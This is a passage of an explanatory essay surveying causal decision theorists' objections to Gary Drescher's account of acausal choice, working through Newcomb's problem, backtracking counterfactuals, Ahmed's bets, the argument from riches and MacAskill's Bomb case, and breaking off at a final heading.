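# Causal decision theorists' objections to Gary Drescher's account of acausal choice

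## What did Drescher claim, and did causal decision theorists answer?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its two dominant views are causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory is the view that an act should be judged by the outcomes it can be expected to cause. The philosophers David Lewis, in a 1981 paper, and James Joyce, in a 1999 book, gave two of its standard formulations. Evidential decision theory is the view that an act should be judged by how good the outcomes are likely to be, given that one performs it. The two views agree in most of life. Studying for an exam, for example, makes a pass more likely and is also a sign that a pass is coming. They disagree when an act is a sign of something good but does nothing to bring it about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision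 Theory*, an agent in that position should prefer an act that helps bring about a good outcome to one that is only a sign of it.

In 2006 the computer scientist Gary Drescher published *Good and Real*, a book about how physics, consciousness, choice and ethics fit into a mechanical universe. In its last third, he claims that it can be rational to act for the sake of something one's action cannot cause, such as money already sealed in a box or the cooperation of a stranger who happens to reason the same way. This claim contradicts causal decision theory. Choosing on such grounds is called acausal choice.

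### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and a sealed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the sealed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the sealed box only if the forecast was that you would take it alone. Nothing you do now will change the contents.

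| | Sealed box full | Sealed box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both theories score an act by averaging its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. They use different probabilities. The evidential value of an act is

V(A) = Σ Pr(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here A is the act, S is a possible state of the sealed box (full or empty), and u(A, S) is the payoff in dollars if one does A and the box is in state S. Pr(S | A) is the probability of S given that one does A, and Σ is the instruction to add up the results for every S. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Then

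V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing, by a margin of $979,000. The causal formula differs in one place:

U(A) = Σ Pr(S) × u(A, S)

Pr(S) is the probability the chooser gives to S without assuming either act. (Lewis's general version replaces S with a full hypothesis about how everything the agent cares about depends causally on the available acts. In this problem those hypotheses come down to "full" and "empty".) Write p for the probability that the box is full. Then

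U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever probability p the chooser gives to the box being full. At p = 0.99, two-boxing is worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000. At p = 0.01, the figures are $11,000 and $10,000.

The conflict arises even if the predictor is far less than 99% reliable. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a defence of causal decision theory, the Toronto statistician Neal (2026) puts the threshold at 50.05%. Above that, the evidential formula favours one box, while the causal formula favours two at any level of accuracy. Neal adds that you can use the predictor's general record as the probability that it is right about you only if nothing you know about yourself makes that record a poor guide to your case. If the predictor is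 right about 90% of people but you have good reason to think you are among the other 10%, the evidential calculation above no longer applies to you.

### Drescher's account of choice

Drescher's argument for one-boxing is longer and starts from determinism. The clearest statement in his own words is his Singularity Summit talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). He asks the audience to imagine a computer program that simulates a small world with agents in it and fixes everything that will ever happen there. One agent stands between some fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out what would happen if it went each way, prefers the fruit, and goes right. For Drescher, choosing consists of this computation. He thinks that objecting that no choice took place because the outcome was already settled is like objecting that nobody really added up a column of numbers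 because the total was already settled. Clark (2006), in a review that shares the title of Drescher's book, *Good and Real*, quotes at length a similar comparison from the book, that a motor exerts force even if physics fixed in advance that it would.

On this account, then, a fixed future gives no reason for resignation. An agent that considers its options and picks the best will do better than one that sits still because it believes nothing can change. The first agent never takes the leftward step over the cliff, because it considered what would follow if it did.

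Drescher's account relies on a relation he calls "would be-if": this would be the case if I did that. He argues that this relation need not follow cause and effect. His main illustration concerns raising one's hand and the state of the universe a billion years ago. If the laws of physics tie a present act to some fact about the past, then that fact would be one way if I acted and another way if I did not, although my act neither causes nor changes it. Drescher says that an act and a goal stand in a "subjunctive means-end relation" when the goal would obtain if the act were done, whether or not the act causes it.

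In Drescher's version of the box problem, the predictor takes a detailed snapshot of your surroundings, including you, and runs it forward as a simulation. You take only the sealed box if and only if the world at the time of the snapshot was in a state that leads, by physical law, to your doing so. The predictor put in the million if and only if the world was in such a state. So the million would be there if you took only the sealed box, but not if you took both. Drescher agrees with causal decision theorists that your choice does not affect what is in the box, but he denies that this settles what you should do. He holds that taking only the sealed box is still a means to the million.

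Causal decision theorists can accept much of this. Their theory does not require free will to break the laws of physics, and Joyce has argued that a choice can be free even when somebody has predicted it. They also have no objection to asking what would be the case under each act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who brought causal decision theory into print in 1978, based it on that question, following a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their formula weights each payoff by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". More recently, Brian Hedden has proposed renaming the theory "counterfactual decision theory".

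They disagree about which of these conditionals are true. Gibbard and Harper hold the past fixed. Taking both boxes has no influence on the prediction, so the probability that the sealed box would be full if I took both is the same as the probability that it is full, and I can expect $1,000 more from taking both than from taking only the sealed one. Drescher lets the past vary with the act, so that if I took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the sealed box empty. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, a statement that the past would have been different if the present act were different. The dispute depends almost entirely on whether someone deciding what to do is entitled to reason with such statements.

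Drescher applies the same reasoning to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He argues that a player who reasons correctly can expect another correct reasoner to reach the same answer, and so has a reason to cooperate without influencing anyone. From there he moves towards an ethics close to the Golden Rule, in which helping others, even when it leaves the helper worse off, can be justified by what others in a similar position would then do.

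In the 2009 talk, Drescher said that his arguments were intuitive and did not rest on a precise formal theory. At the end, he added that a fully convincing case would need an account of the "would be-if" relation, which he had not presented. He mentioned that Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had formal accounts of such conditionals, but doubted that these were the right ones for making choices. He offered answers that a successful theory would have to give in a few key cases if rational people were not to regret being rational. The one-boxing verdict is therefore partly an input to the theory, and a causalist who rejects the verdict has no independent definition of the relation to dispute.

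He also said that the book "sketches what could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". This matters because causalists already had arguments against evidentialism when the book came out. If the subjunctive link is just a strong correlation between act and outcome, all of those arguments apply to Drescher's account. If it is more than a correlation, he needs to explain what else it involves.

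### Who replied

The causal decision theorists best placed to answer Drescher mostly did not, and there seems to be no paper or review in which any causal decision theorist discusses Drescher by name. Timing explains only part of this. Lewis died in 2001, five years before Drescher's book appeared. Joyce's main book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, dates from 1999, but Joyce has kept writing about Newcomb's problem since then.

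Drescher is absent from several discussions where one might expect to find him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, and Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden for the view that one-boxing is correct. Neal cites about forty works, but not Drescher's book. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) observes that many people in fields related to artificial intelligence would take one box even if they could see what was in both, and that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls such people "insane". Drescher, a computer scientist, holds exactly this position, but Greene does not name him there.

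The comments that address the book come from other writers. Clark praised it warmly but admitted that the argument about acting for the sake of what is already the case was still not intuitive after a first reading. Clark also disclosed that Drescher considered himself an ally of the naturalism Clark promotes. Peter McCluskey's blog review, *Good and Real* (2009), accepts the one-boxing conclusion but rejects the reasoning for it. Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, also had trouble making sense of the subjunctive relation, and remarked with some concern that neither causalists nor evidentialists seemed to see a need to rebut the book or comment on it. A participant in the same discussion reported that Drescher now considered the book's approach to decision theory inadequate and was starting afresh. This report is second-hand, but it is consistent with what Drescher said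 in public in 2009.

Professional philosophers' silence about the book is not evidence that Drescher was wrong or that causal decision theorists had no reply. Philosophers leave many books unanswered, and this one came from outside the field, covered topics from quantum mechanics to morality, and offered no formal theory of choice to refute. Clark guessed at the time that the range of topics alone might make specialists suspicious.

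The case against Drescher has to be put together from three kinds of writing, which are not equally strong evidence. Direct comments on his book certainly address his view, but they are few, short and mostly informal, and their writers were not defending causal decision theory.

Causalist arguments made for other purposes are much more careful. Most are older than the book. Lewis, Joyce, and Gibbard and Harper were arguing with evidentialists, so each of their arguments needs checking against what Drescher says before it counts as an objection to him. Neal, writing twenty years after the book, shows why this matters. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, which is how Drescher's predictor works. On a functionalist view of the mind, where the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, you could not then tell whether you were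 the real chooser or the simulated one. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the money to go into the box, so causal decision theory itself recommends one-boxing. If Neal is right, causal decision theory and Drescher's account agree on his favourite version of the problem, and a causalist can accept his verdict there while rejecting the non-causal link he uses to reach it. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is cruder and guesses by sorting people into categories and looking at past behaviour.

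Philosophers have also criticized functional decision theory in detail. This later proposal says that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) lists Drescher's book among half a dozen earlier works with similar ideas, and Drescher said in 2009 that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others might be converging on a more rigorous version of what he was after. Criticism of the theory is the richest source of objections to Drescher's account, but also the source whose objections are most likely not to apply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on a mathematical function that agent and predictor both compute, while Drescher's argument about the boxes needs only a lawful tie between the act and the past. An objection to the function may therefore not apply to Drescher, but an objection to choosing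 for the sake of what one cannot cause applies to him as much as to them.

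## Is it magical thinking to act for what one cannot cause?

### Managing the news

The basic causalist objection to one-boxing predates Drescher's book. Lewis's *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) objects that evidential decision theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Taking only one box is a sign that the million is there, but acting to get that sign does not put the money in the box.

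A harsher name for the same complaint is magical thinking, the psychological term for believing that one's thoughts or gestures can bring about events they have no influence on. The term does not literally fit Drescher, who says outright that the choice neither causes nor changes what is in the box. The charge must be that he reasons as if it did, treating an act that is only a sign of a good past as a way to secure one. Drescher would dispute that the act is only a sign.

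Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a case that isolates the supposed mistake. You may take the left box or the right box, and both hold the same sum. A predictor, which you are certain is accurate, has foreseen your choice. If it foresaw that you would take the left box, each box holds $100. If it foresaw the right, each holds $10. Under the evidential formula, the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10, so an evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take the left one. Under the causal formula, both boxes are worth the same.

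Gallow admits that taking the left box seems sensible, but attributes this to an "illusion of control". As you lean towards the left box, you become more confident that the boxes hold $100. You control that confidence but not what the boxes hold. Gallow suggests imagining that you are watching a friend choose while you can see inside the boxes. Whatever you saw, you would think your friend was wasting money by paying $90 for one of two boxes with the same contents.

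### The friend who sees into the box

*Good and Real* describes a similar friend, who can see inside the sealed box. If you ask this friend which choice would leave you richer, you already know the answer, because taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer whatever your friend sees. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the Princeton philosopher Kment restates a related argument that Nozick made in 1969. You can be sure that you would take both boxes if you knew what was in the sealed one. It seems reasonable to defer to your better-informed self, so you should take both now.

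An evidentialist can answer that your choice is evidence about the money for you but not for the friend, who has already seen it. This answer is not enough for Drescher, because he would leave the $1,000 behind even in the transparent-box version of the problem, where the chooser can see the million. His better-informed self would also take one box, so he has to reject the first step of Nozick's argument. He also has to say that the friend gives bad advice despite knowing exactly what is in the box. He would say this because the friend assumes the million would still be there if you took both. The friend makes the causalist case more vivid, but the case still rests on that assumption, which Drescher denies.

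### Two ways of asking what would happen

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, borrows an example from Frank Jackson to show how the assumptions behind a counterfactual can differ. You are standing on a high roof with no safety net below. A bystander says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net and you would live. Neither of you seems to have said anything false. The bystander holds your surroundings fixed and works out what jumping would lead to, while you hold your good sense fixed and work out what must have come before the jump. Your reply is a backtracking counterfactual, and it would be insane to jump because of it.

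Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says that two-boxers distinguish the two kinds of conditional and find only the ordinary kind persuasive. The conditional that convinces them is that they would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one box. On Lewis's 1979 theory of such conditionals, as Kment explains it, you imagine a world just like ours until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the laws of nature (a "miracle") produces the act, and the laws hold again afterward. If the world is deterministic, a different act requires a miracle, because the actual past and the laws allow only the act you actually perform. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty before the miracle, so its contents stay the same.

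Drescher instead keeps the laws and lets the past differ. Gallow lists several philosophers, including Cian Dorr, who hold that in a deterministic world the past would have been different all the way back if you had acted otherwise. But Kment points out that these differences might be very small. Slightly different particle positions long ago could be enough to make you reach for another box, without changing anything as large as a pile of banknotes. So dropping Lewis's miracle is not enough to give Drescher the empty box he needs. He also needs a predictor sensitive enough to detect whatever differences would have led to the other choice.

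Another objection concerns what these sentences mean in English. Schwarz raises it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which includes parts of a referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the larger one is empty, and the predictor is sometimes wrong. What would happen if you took only the larger box? Schwarz thinks the natural answer is that you would get an empty box, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares appear to hold that you would find a million in it. Schwarz adds that how well one-boxers do in the long run is irrelevant, because the question is whether an English sentence is true. Schwarz accepts Terry Horgan's point that a backtracking reading can become available when the predictor is highly reliable, and on that reading it is true that you would get the million. But the ordinary reading remains available too, and is much more natural when the predictor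 is less reliable.

Schwarz's objection also applies to Drescher, though Schwarz was not writing about him. In the 2009 talk, Drescher imagines looking at a million dollars in an open box and says that if he took both boxes, the million would not be there. The objection does not refute him, because he was looking for whichever "would be-if" relation is right for making choices, and that need not be the one English speakers usually mean. But it means he needs an example in which the backtracking answer is clearly the one to act on.

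### Raising a hand to settle the past

Drescher's hand-raising example assumes a deterministic universe. It defines a predicate P that is true of the whole state of the universe at a given moment if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later, and false otherwise. Suppose that Drescher wants, on a whim, P to have been true of the universe a billion years ago. He need only raise his right hand, or keep it down if he would rather P had been false.

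Drescher does not claim to have caused or changed anything in the past, but he could not reasonably raise his hand and expect P to have been false. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as about raising his hand. Keeping his hand down because nobody can change the past would again be fatalism.

This reasoning is not obviously magical, and it does seem to show that an act can be worth doing because of how the past would then have been. P does describe the past, since the ancient universe either was or was not in one of the states that lead to a raised hand. But those states need have nothing else in common, so wanting P to have been true looks very much like wanting the hand to be up. A causalist can say that Drescher raised his hand in the ordinary way and then described the result as a fact about the past. It is harder to say that money in a sealed box is just the act described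 differently. Drescher connects the money to facts like P through the predictor, whose snapshot is meant to reveal whether such a fact holds.

### Ahmed's bets

Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, has devised a bet on facts of this sort. In Kment's version, you are certain that determinism is true, and you choose whether to raise your arm. Either way, you are betting on whether the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that you would keep it down.

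| | The past guaranteed "arm down" | The past did not guarantee it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If you raise your arm, the past did not guarantee that you would keep it down, and you lose $1. If you keep it down, the past did guarantee it, and you win $1. You know all this in advance, so keeping your arm down looks like the only sensible choice, and both Ahmed and Kment say that it is. Now write q for your probability that the past guaranteed "arm down". Since you cannot influence the past, the causal formula uses the same q for both acts:

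U(raise) = 10q − 1 × (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(keep down) = 1q − 10 × (1 − q) = 11q − 10

Raising your arm comes out $9 ahead whatever q is, so causal decision theory, in its usual form, recommends a certain loss of $1 over a certain gain of $1. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with raising your arm in place of taking both boxes, except that there is no predictor and no possibility of error. Drescher's example involved a whim about P, but here ignoring the link to the past costs money every time.

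Ahmed also devised bets on the laws of nature. In Gallow's adaptation, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there is never a miracle, meaning a violation of those laws. Bet A pays $10 if there is never a miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is never a miracle and $11 if there is one. Plainly you should take A. But on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, if you are going to take A, a miracle would have occurred had you taken B instead, so B would have paid $11. If you are going to take B, a miracle would have occurred had you taken A, so A would have paid nothing. B comes out ahead in both cases, so a causalist who relies on Lewis's theory has to recommend it.

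Drescher avoids this result because he keeps the laws fixed. It is less clear that he avoids the companion case, in which you are certain what the initial conditions of the universe were. Bet A pays $10 if they were as you think and nothing otherwise. Bet B pays $1 if they were as you think and $11 otherwise. Again you should take A. But if the past varies with the act, someone about to take A has to say that if they had taken B, the initial conditions would have been different and B would have paid $11. Gallow is arguing against causalists who let counterfactuals backtrack, but Drescher reasons the same way when he looks at a million dollars and says that it would be absent if he took both boxes. He would presumably recommend A, but without a formal account of his relation, it is hard to say what justifies backtracking in one case and not the other.

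### How causalists answer the bets

Some causalists deny that the bets are a fair test. Gallow cites Joyce for the view that they are not genuine decisions, and Dorr for the suggestion that the situations are too outlandish for us to trust our judgements about them. Joyce's view is a little awkward for him but consistent with *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, where he resisted the same claim about Newcomb's problem from Richard Jeffrey, the founder of evidential decision theory. With a fallible predictor you could take both boxes and find the million, whereas in the arm-raising bet you are certain that two of the four outcomes are impossible. But if the predictor in Drescher's story is perfect, the story shares this feature with the arm-raising bet. Anyone who sets Ahmed's cases aside for this reason may also have to set aside that version of Newcomb's problem, instead of insisting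 on taking both boxes.

Gallow prefers to repair the theory of counterfactuals. On the repaired theory, if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same and no miracle would have broken the laws. Causal decision theory then recommends bet A in both of Gallow's cases. The repair requires giving up a principle of standard theories: if Q would be true and R would be true, then whatever Q and R together guarantee would be true. The same initial conditions and unbroken laws guarantee the choice you actually made, so the principle would imply that if you had chosen differently, you would have chosen the same. Gallow instead works out each counterfactual from a model of what influences what, in which changing the act does not change anything the act does not influence. This solves the problem for bets on things you already know. It probably does not help with the arm-raising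 bet, where holding the past fixed is what puts raising your arm $9 ahead.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) replies to a stricter argument by Adam Elga, who combines two problems about raising a hand. In the first, you bet on a well-supported deterministic theory by raising your hand and against it by keeping your hand down. In the second, you get a large prize if the theory and the actual past together imply that you raise your hand, and a small extra prize if you keep it down. A causalist wants to raise the hand in the first problem and, because the second is a Newcomb problem, keep it down there. Elga proved that no single set of probabilities can justify both choices, provided that combinations the theory rules out still have zero probability when you suppose that you perform an act.

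Fusco accepts the proof but denies that a causalist needs a single set of probabilities. The prizes on offer affect what you expect to do, which is evidence about what the laws predicted. The probabilities therefore shift as you deliberate, and they shift differently in the two problems. In Fusco's example, someone in New Jersey starts out 75% confident that a very good predictor foresaw them staying the night in Hoboken rather than going to Secaucus. In one problem, the predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw going. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. The person leans towards staying, and leaning that way makes staying look even better. In the other problem, the predictor paid $20 into the person's bank account if it foresaw staying, and there is $5 to collect in Secaucus regardless. Going is then $5 better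 at any probability. The same person can therefore start with the same beliefs and rationally stay in one case and go in the other.

If this is right, Elga has not shown that causal decision theory is inconsistent. But Fusco's method cannot change the advice about the arm-raising bet, because raising your arm is worth $9 more than not raising it, whatever probabilities you assign.

Kment concedes more to Drescher. On Kment's theory, you should use the evidential formula assuming that facts outside your influence determine your act, and the causal formula assuming that they do not. You then average the two results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. This gives the intuitive answer to Ahmed's bets and still recommends two boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem. In Drescher's version, where the past does determine the choice, the theory would favour one box. Kment starts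 from the view that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, so it would be hard to dismiss Drescher's verdict as superstition. But Kment reaches that verdict without saying that the act is a means to anything in the past.

### Causation, correlation or something else

McCluskey's review is about whether Drescher needs that further claim. McCluskey describes the subjunctive relation as something between causation and correlation, and cannot see why it should count as more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to causation. A mere correlation would leave Drescher open to Lewis's complaint, while causation would let a causal decision theorist take one box too, without any new relation. McCluskey accepts causation, and says that choosing one box causes the money to be there, in a counterintuitive sense of "causes". In McCluskey's view, Drescher missed this answer because his concept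 of choice was not clear enough. McCluskey argues that you can make a choice at a different time from when you notice that it is irrevocable.

Drescher can reply that the tie between the act and P in the hand-raising example is more than a correlation, because the laws allow no exceptions to it. He can say this without claiming that the hand caused anything a billion years ago. But he also needs to explain when such a tie makes an act a means to an end, and another example in his book shows why. Someone who crosses the street only when it is safe might reason that if they were to cross now, the road would be clear. This is true in the same way as the remark about the safety net, but acting on it without looking could be fatal. Drescher describes a possible world in which he crosses despite the danger because cosmic rays or something similar have suddenly disrupted his competence at crossing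 streets. The traffic is still there in that world, so crossing is not a means to a clear road, even though it is normally a sign of one.

Much like Lewis's miracle, however, this cosmic ray changes the act and leaves the surroundings as they were. Suppose a ray strikes just before you choose, after the predictor has put in the million, and makes you grab both boxes. You leave with $1,001,000. Drescher can answer that a good enough snapshot would have included the ray, so the predictor would have foreseen its effect and left the box empty. This answer is complete for the raised hand, because P concerns the total state of the universe, which would include any ray. But his predictor takes a local snapshot and is highly accurate, not perfect, so it would have missed some of the ways you could come to take both boxes. Drescher has to explain why the chooser may ignore these when the pedestrian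 may not.

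## Does it count in Drescher's favour that one-boxers end up richer?

Whatever the link between the choice and the money, people who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, and people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Drescher thinks this is evidence about which choice is rational. According to the transcript of his 2009 talk, he finds a theory highly suspect if its followers end up lamenting their own rationality.

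Drescher considers the reply that Newcomb's problem is like an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. The best students fail that exam, but nobody would conclude that they answered badly. He answers that those students don't know the exam is rigged. In Newcomb's problem you learn the rules before you choose, so you can take them into account.

But a causal decision theorist who knew the exam was rigged would write wrong answers too, because doing so would cause them to get points. Newcomb's problem is more like an exam in which the examiner awarded most of the points last week, based on a forecast of your answers, and gives a small bonus for each right answer today. Knowing the rules helps you with last week's points only if it makes sense to act for the sake of something you cannot cause, which is what Drescher is trying to show.

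### Who had a chance at the million?

In 1981, Lewis answered the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He said that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because their box held no million when they chose. The riches, he wrote, "were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational choice causes the reward.

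Lewis did not expect this to persuade one-boxers, and he proved that they can consistently reject it. His proof considers a predictor who instead announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the evidential standard. That standard favours one-boxing if the probability of the million is higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). Every possible verdict about which choice is irrational then leads to a contradiction. If either choice is irrational, the million goes to the people who make it, which makes that choice rational. If the choices tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million and two-boxing is better by $1,000, which means the choices do not tie.

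An evidentialist who knows the rules can never expect a big reward for choosing irrationally, because on the evidentialist view, expecting the reward makes the choice rational. Drescher's answer about the exam relies on much the same idea. Causalists do not share it, and Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff.

Adam Bales agrees in *Richness and rationality* (2018). Suppose black-haired people get $1,000,000 for pressing a button marked "black", blonde people get $100 for pressing one marked "blonde", and pressing the wrong button pays nothing. Those who press "black" end up far richer, but a blonde person who pressed "blonde" made no mistake. Bales proposes that comparing people's winnings is fair only if their circumstances differ only in their decisions and in what those decisions make a difference to. If making a difference means causing, comparing one-boxers with two-boxers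 is unfair, because they mostly faced boxes with different contents and their decisions didn't cause that difference. If it means providing evidence, the comparison is fair. The argument from riches therefore works only for someone who has already rejected causal decision theory.

Drescher could say that a choice makes a difference to anything that would have been different if one had chosen differently. The comparison would then be fair, but he would be using his account to defend the argument from riches, so the argument could not also support his account.

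In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow calculates the comparison a causalist would accept, between one-boxers and two-boxers who face the same boxes. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, but one-boxers find the million in 90% of their rounds and two-boxers in only 10%. If both faced the same boxes, two-boxing would average $1,000 more: $101,000 against $100,000 with the two-boxers' boxes, and $901,000 against $900,000 with the one-boxers' boxes. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, likewise separates doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions.

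The causalist comparison also has a problem, which Gallow illustrates with two doors. A predictor who is right 80% of the time hides $100 behind the door you are not expected to choose. If you choose black, you average $20, but choosing white in the same rounds would have averaged $80. If you choose white, the reverse is true. Either choice is therefore wrong by this comparison. Causalists have reason to reject the one-boxers' measure of success, but their replacement needs more work.

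### A million in plain view

The disagreement is sharpest when both boxes are transparent. In Drescher's version, the predictor runs a simulation in which you see a million dollars in the larger box. The predictor puts a real million in that box if the simulated you takes only that box, and leaves it empty if the simulated you takes both. You now see a million dollars in one box and $1,000 in the other, and Drescher says you should leave the $1,000.

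Drescher's argument has the same two steps as for the sealed box. You would take only the larger box if and only if the past was such that you would do so on seeing a million in it, and the predictor put in the million if and only if the past was like that. So if you took both boxes, the million would not be there, even though it is there and cannot change. Drescher admits that this is "shockingly counter-intuitive", but points out that people who reject it never see the million, so they do worse than people who accept it.

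Most evidential decision theorists disagree with Drescher about the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Once you have seen the million, taking both boxes gives you no new evidence about whether it is there, so they favour taking both. Greene observes that in a world of transparent Newcomb problems, causal and evidential decision theorists both tend to end up poor. Gallow imagines a two-boxer using such a case to answer a one-boxer who boasts of her winnings. A third contestant, Fred, saw a million in an open box, left the $1,000 beside it, and won more from that game than either of them had. The one-boxer thinks Fred chose badly, so she has to explain why his winnings don't count in favour of his choice. Drescher thinks Fred chose correctly, so he doesn't have to explain the winnings away. He is therefore more consistent than the evidentialists in treating wealth as a sign of good choices,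 but he has to defend Fred's decision to leave the $1,000.

Schwarz argues that the answer depends on how you measure success. He was writing about functional decision theory, which also recommends leaving the $1,000, but his point applies to Drescher too. Anyone who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. A reader objected that with a perfect predictor, nobody who would take both ever sees the million. Schwarz replied that he meant predictors who sometimes make mistakes. Drescher's predictor is also fallible, so Drescher cannot rule out a two-boxer who sees the million.

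Schwarz makes the same complaint about the case where the larger box is empty, but this doesn't affect Drescher, whose predictor checks only what you would do if you saw $1,000,000 in the box. If the box is empty, Drescher's argument gives you no reason to leave the $1,000.

Suppose that Drescher's predictor is right 99% of the time and that everyone takes both boxes when the larger one is empty. The two ways of measuring success then give these results:

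| What you do if you see the million | Average payoff before you see the boxes | Payoff once you see the million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the larger box | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

Drescher's remark about who does better is about the average. Schwarz thinks a better test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, though he says he cannot prove this.

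### Guaranteed Payoffs and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that is close to Schwarz's point. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what the payoff of each act would be, you should choose the act with the highest payoff.

In MacAskill's example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so your reputation does not matter.

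Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends taking Left. If your decision procedure produced "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100.

Drescher's advice to take only the visible million violates Guaranteed Payoffs even without the bomb example, since the chooser can see both sums and takes the smaller total. Drescher denies that taking both boxes is certain to pay $1,001,000, because he holds that the million would be absent if the chooser took both. A causal decision theorist will not accept that, so the principle is unlikely to change either side's mind.

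It is less clear that Drescher has to take Left in Bomb. When he leaves the $1,000, he acts for a million that is there. He relies on a claim about what would be true if he took both boxes, and since he does not take both, nothing that happens can disprove it. In Bomb, he would be taking Left because Left would then be empty, and the explosion would prove him wrong. He could therefore say that an act is not a means to an end when you can see that the end does not obtain. But his two-step argument does not include this restriction, and both steps hold in Bomb. You would take Left if and only if the past was a certain way, and the predictor left out the bomb if and only if she found it that way. Drescher would have to add the restriction and justify it.

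A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that he also leaves open what the simulated chooser sees. If the simulated chooser sees an empty Left box, they take it. A real chooser who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and can take Right without going against functional decision theory. The argument for taking Left works only if the simulated chooser also sees a bomb.

### Judging a policy by earlier probabilities

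Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory, replied to MacAskill that a policy should be judged by the probabilities that held before the situation arose. A policy of taking Right costs $100, while taking Left costs nothing but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Left is therefore better unless you consider that death worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski compares someone who objects after seeing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at superb odds, lost, and now says the bet was irrational.

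MacAskill had objected that this standard ignores what people learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, avocado is the better choice, but obviously you should choose hummus. Demski answers that the policy of choosing whichever you turn out to like does best even by the earlier probabilities. So in ordinary cases you can follow the standard and still learn from experience. Following it leads to unusual choices in cases such as Bomb, where someone predicts how you would react to seeing something and uses the prediction to decide whether you see it.

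This is a coherent way to rank policies, but the comparison with the gambler is not quite right, because the gambler cannot withdraw the bet after the dice have landed, while the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. A causalist can agree that taking Left was the better policy and still ask why that should decide what to do now.

Demski's standard also goes further than Drescher's account. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of functional decision theory posted on LessWrong in August 2025, discusses a case called counterfactual mugging. An honest predictor tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so Demski's standard favours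 paying. But how the coin landed does not depend on whether you pay. If you paid, it would still have landed tails and you would be $100 poorer. Drescher's subjunctive link therefore gives you no reason to pay, and he would need a further argument to adopt Demski's standard.

### Could you be the hypothetical chooser?

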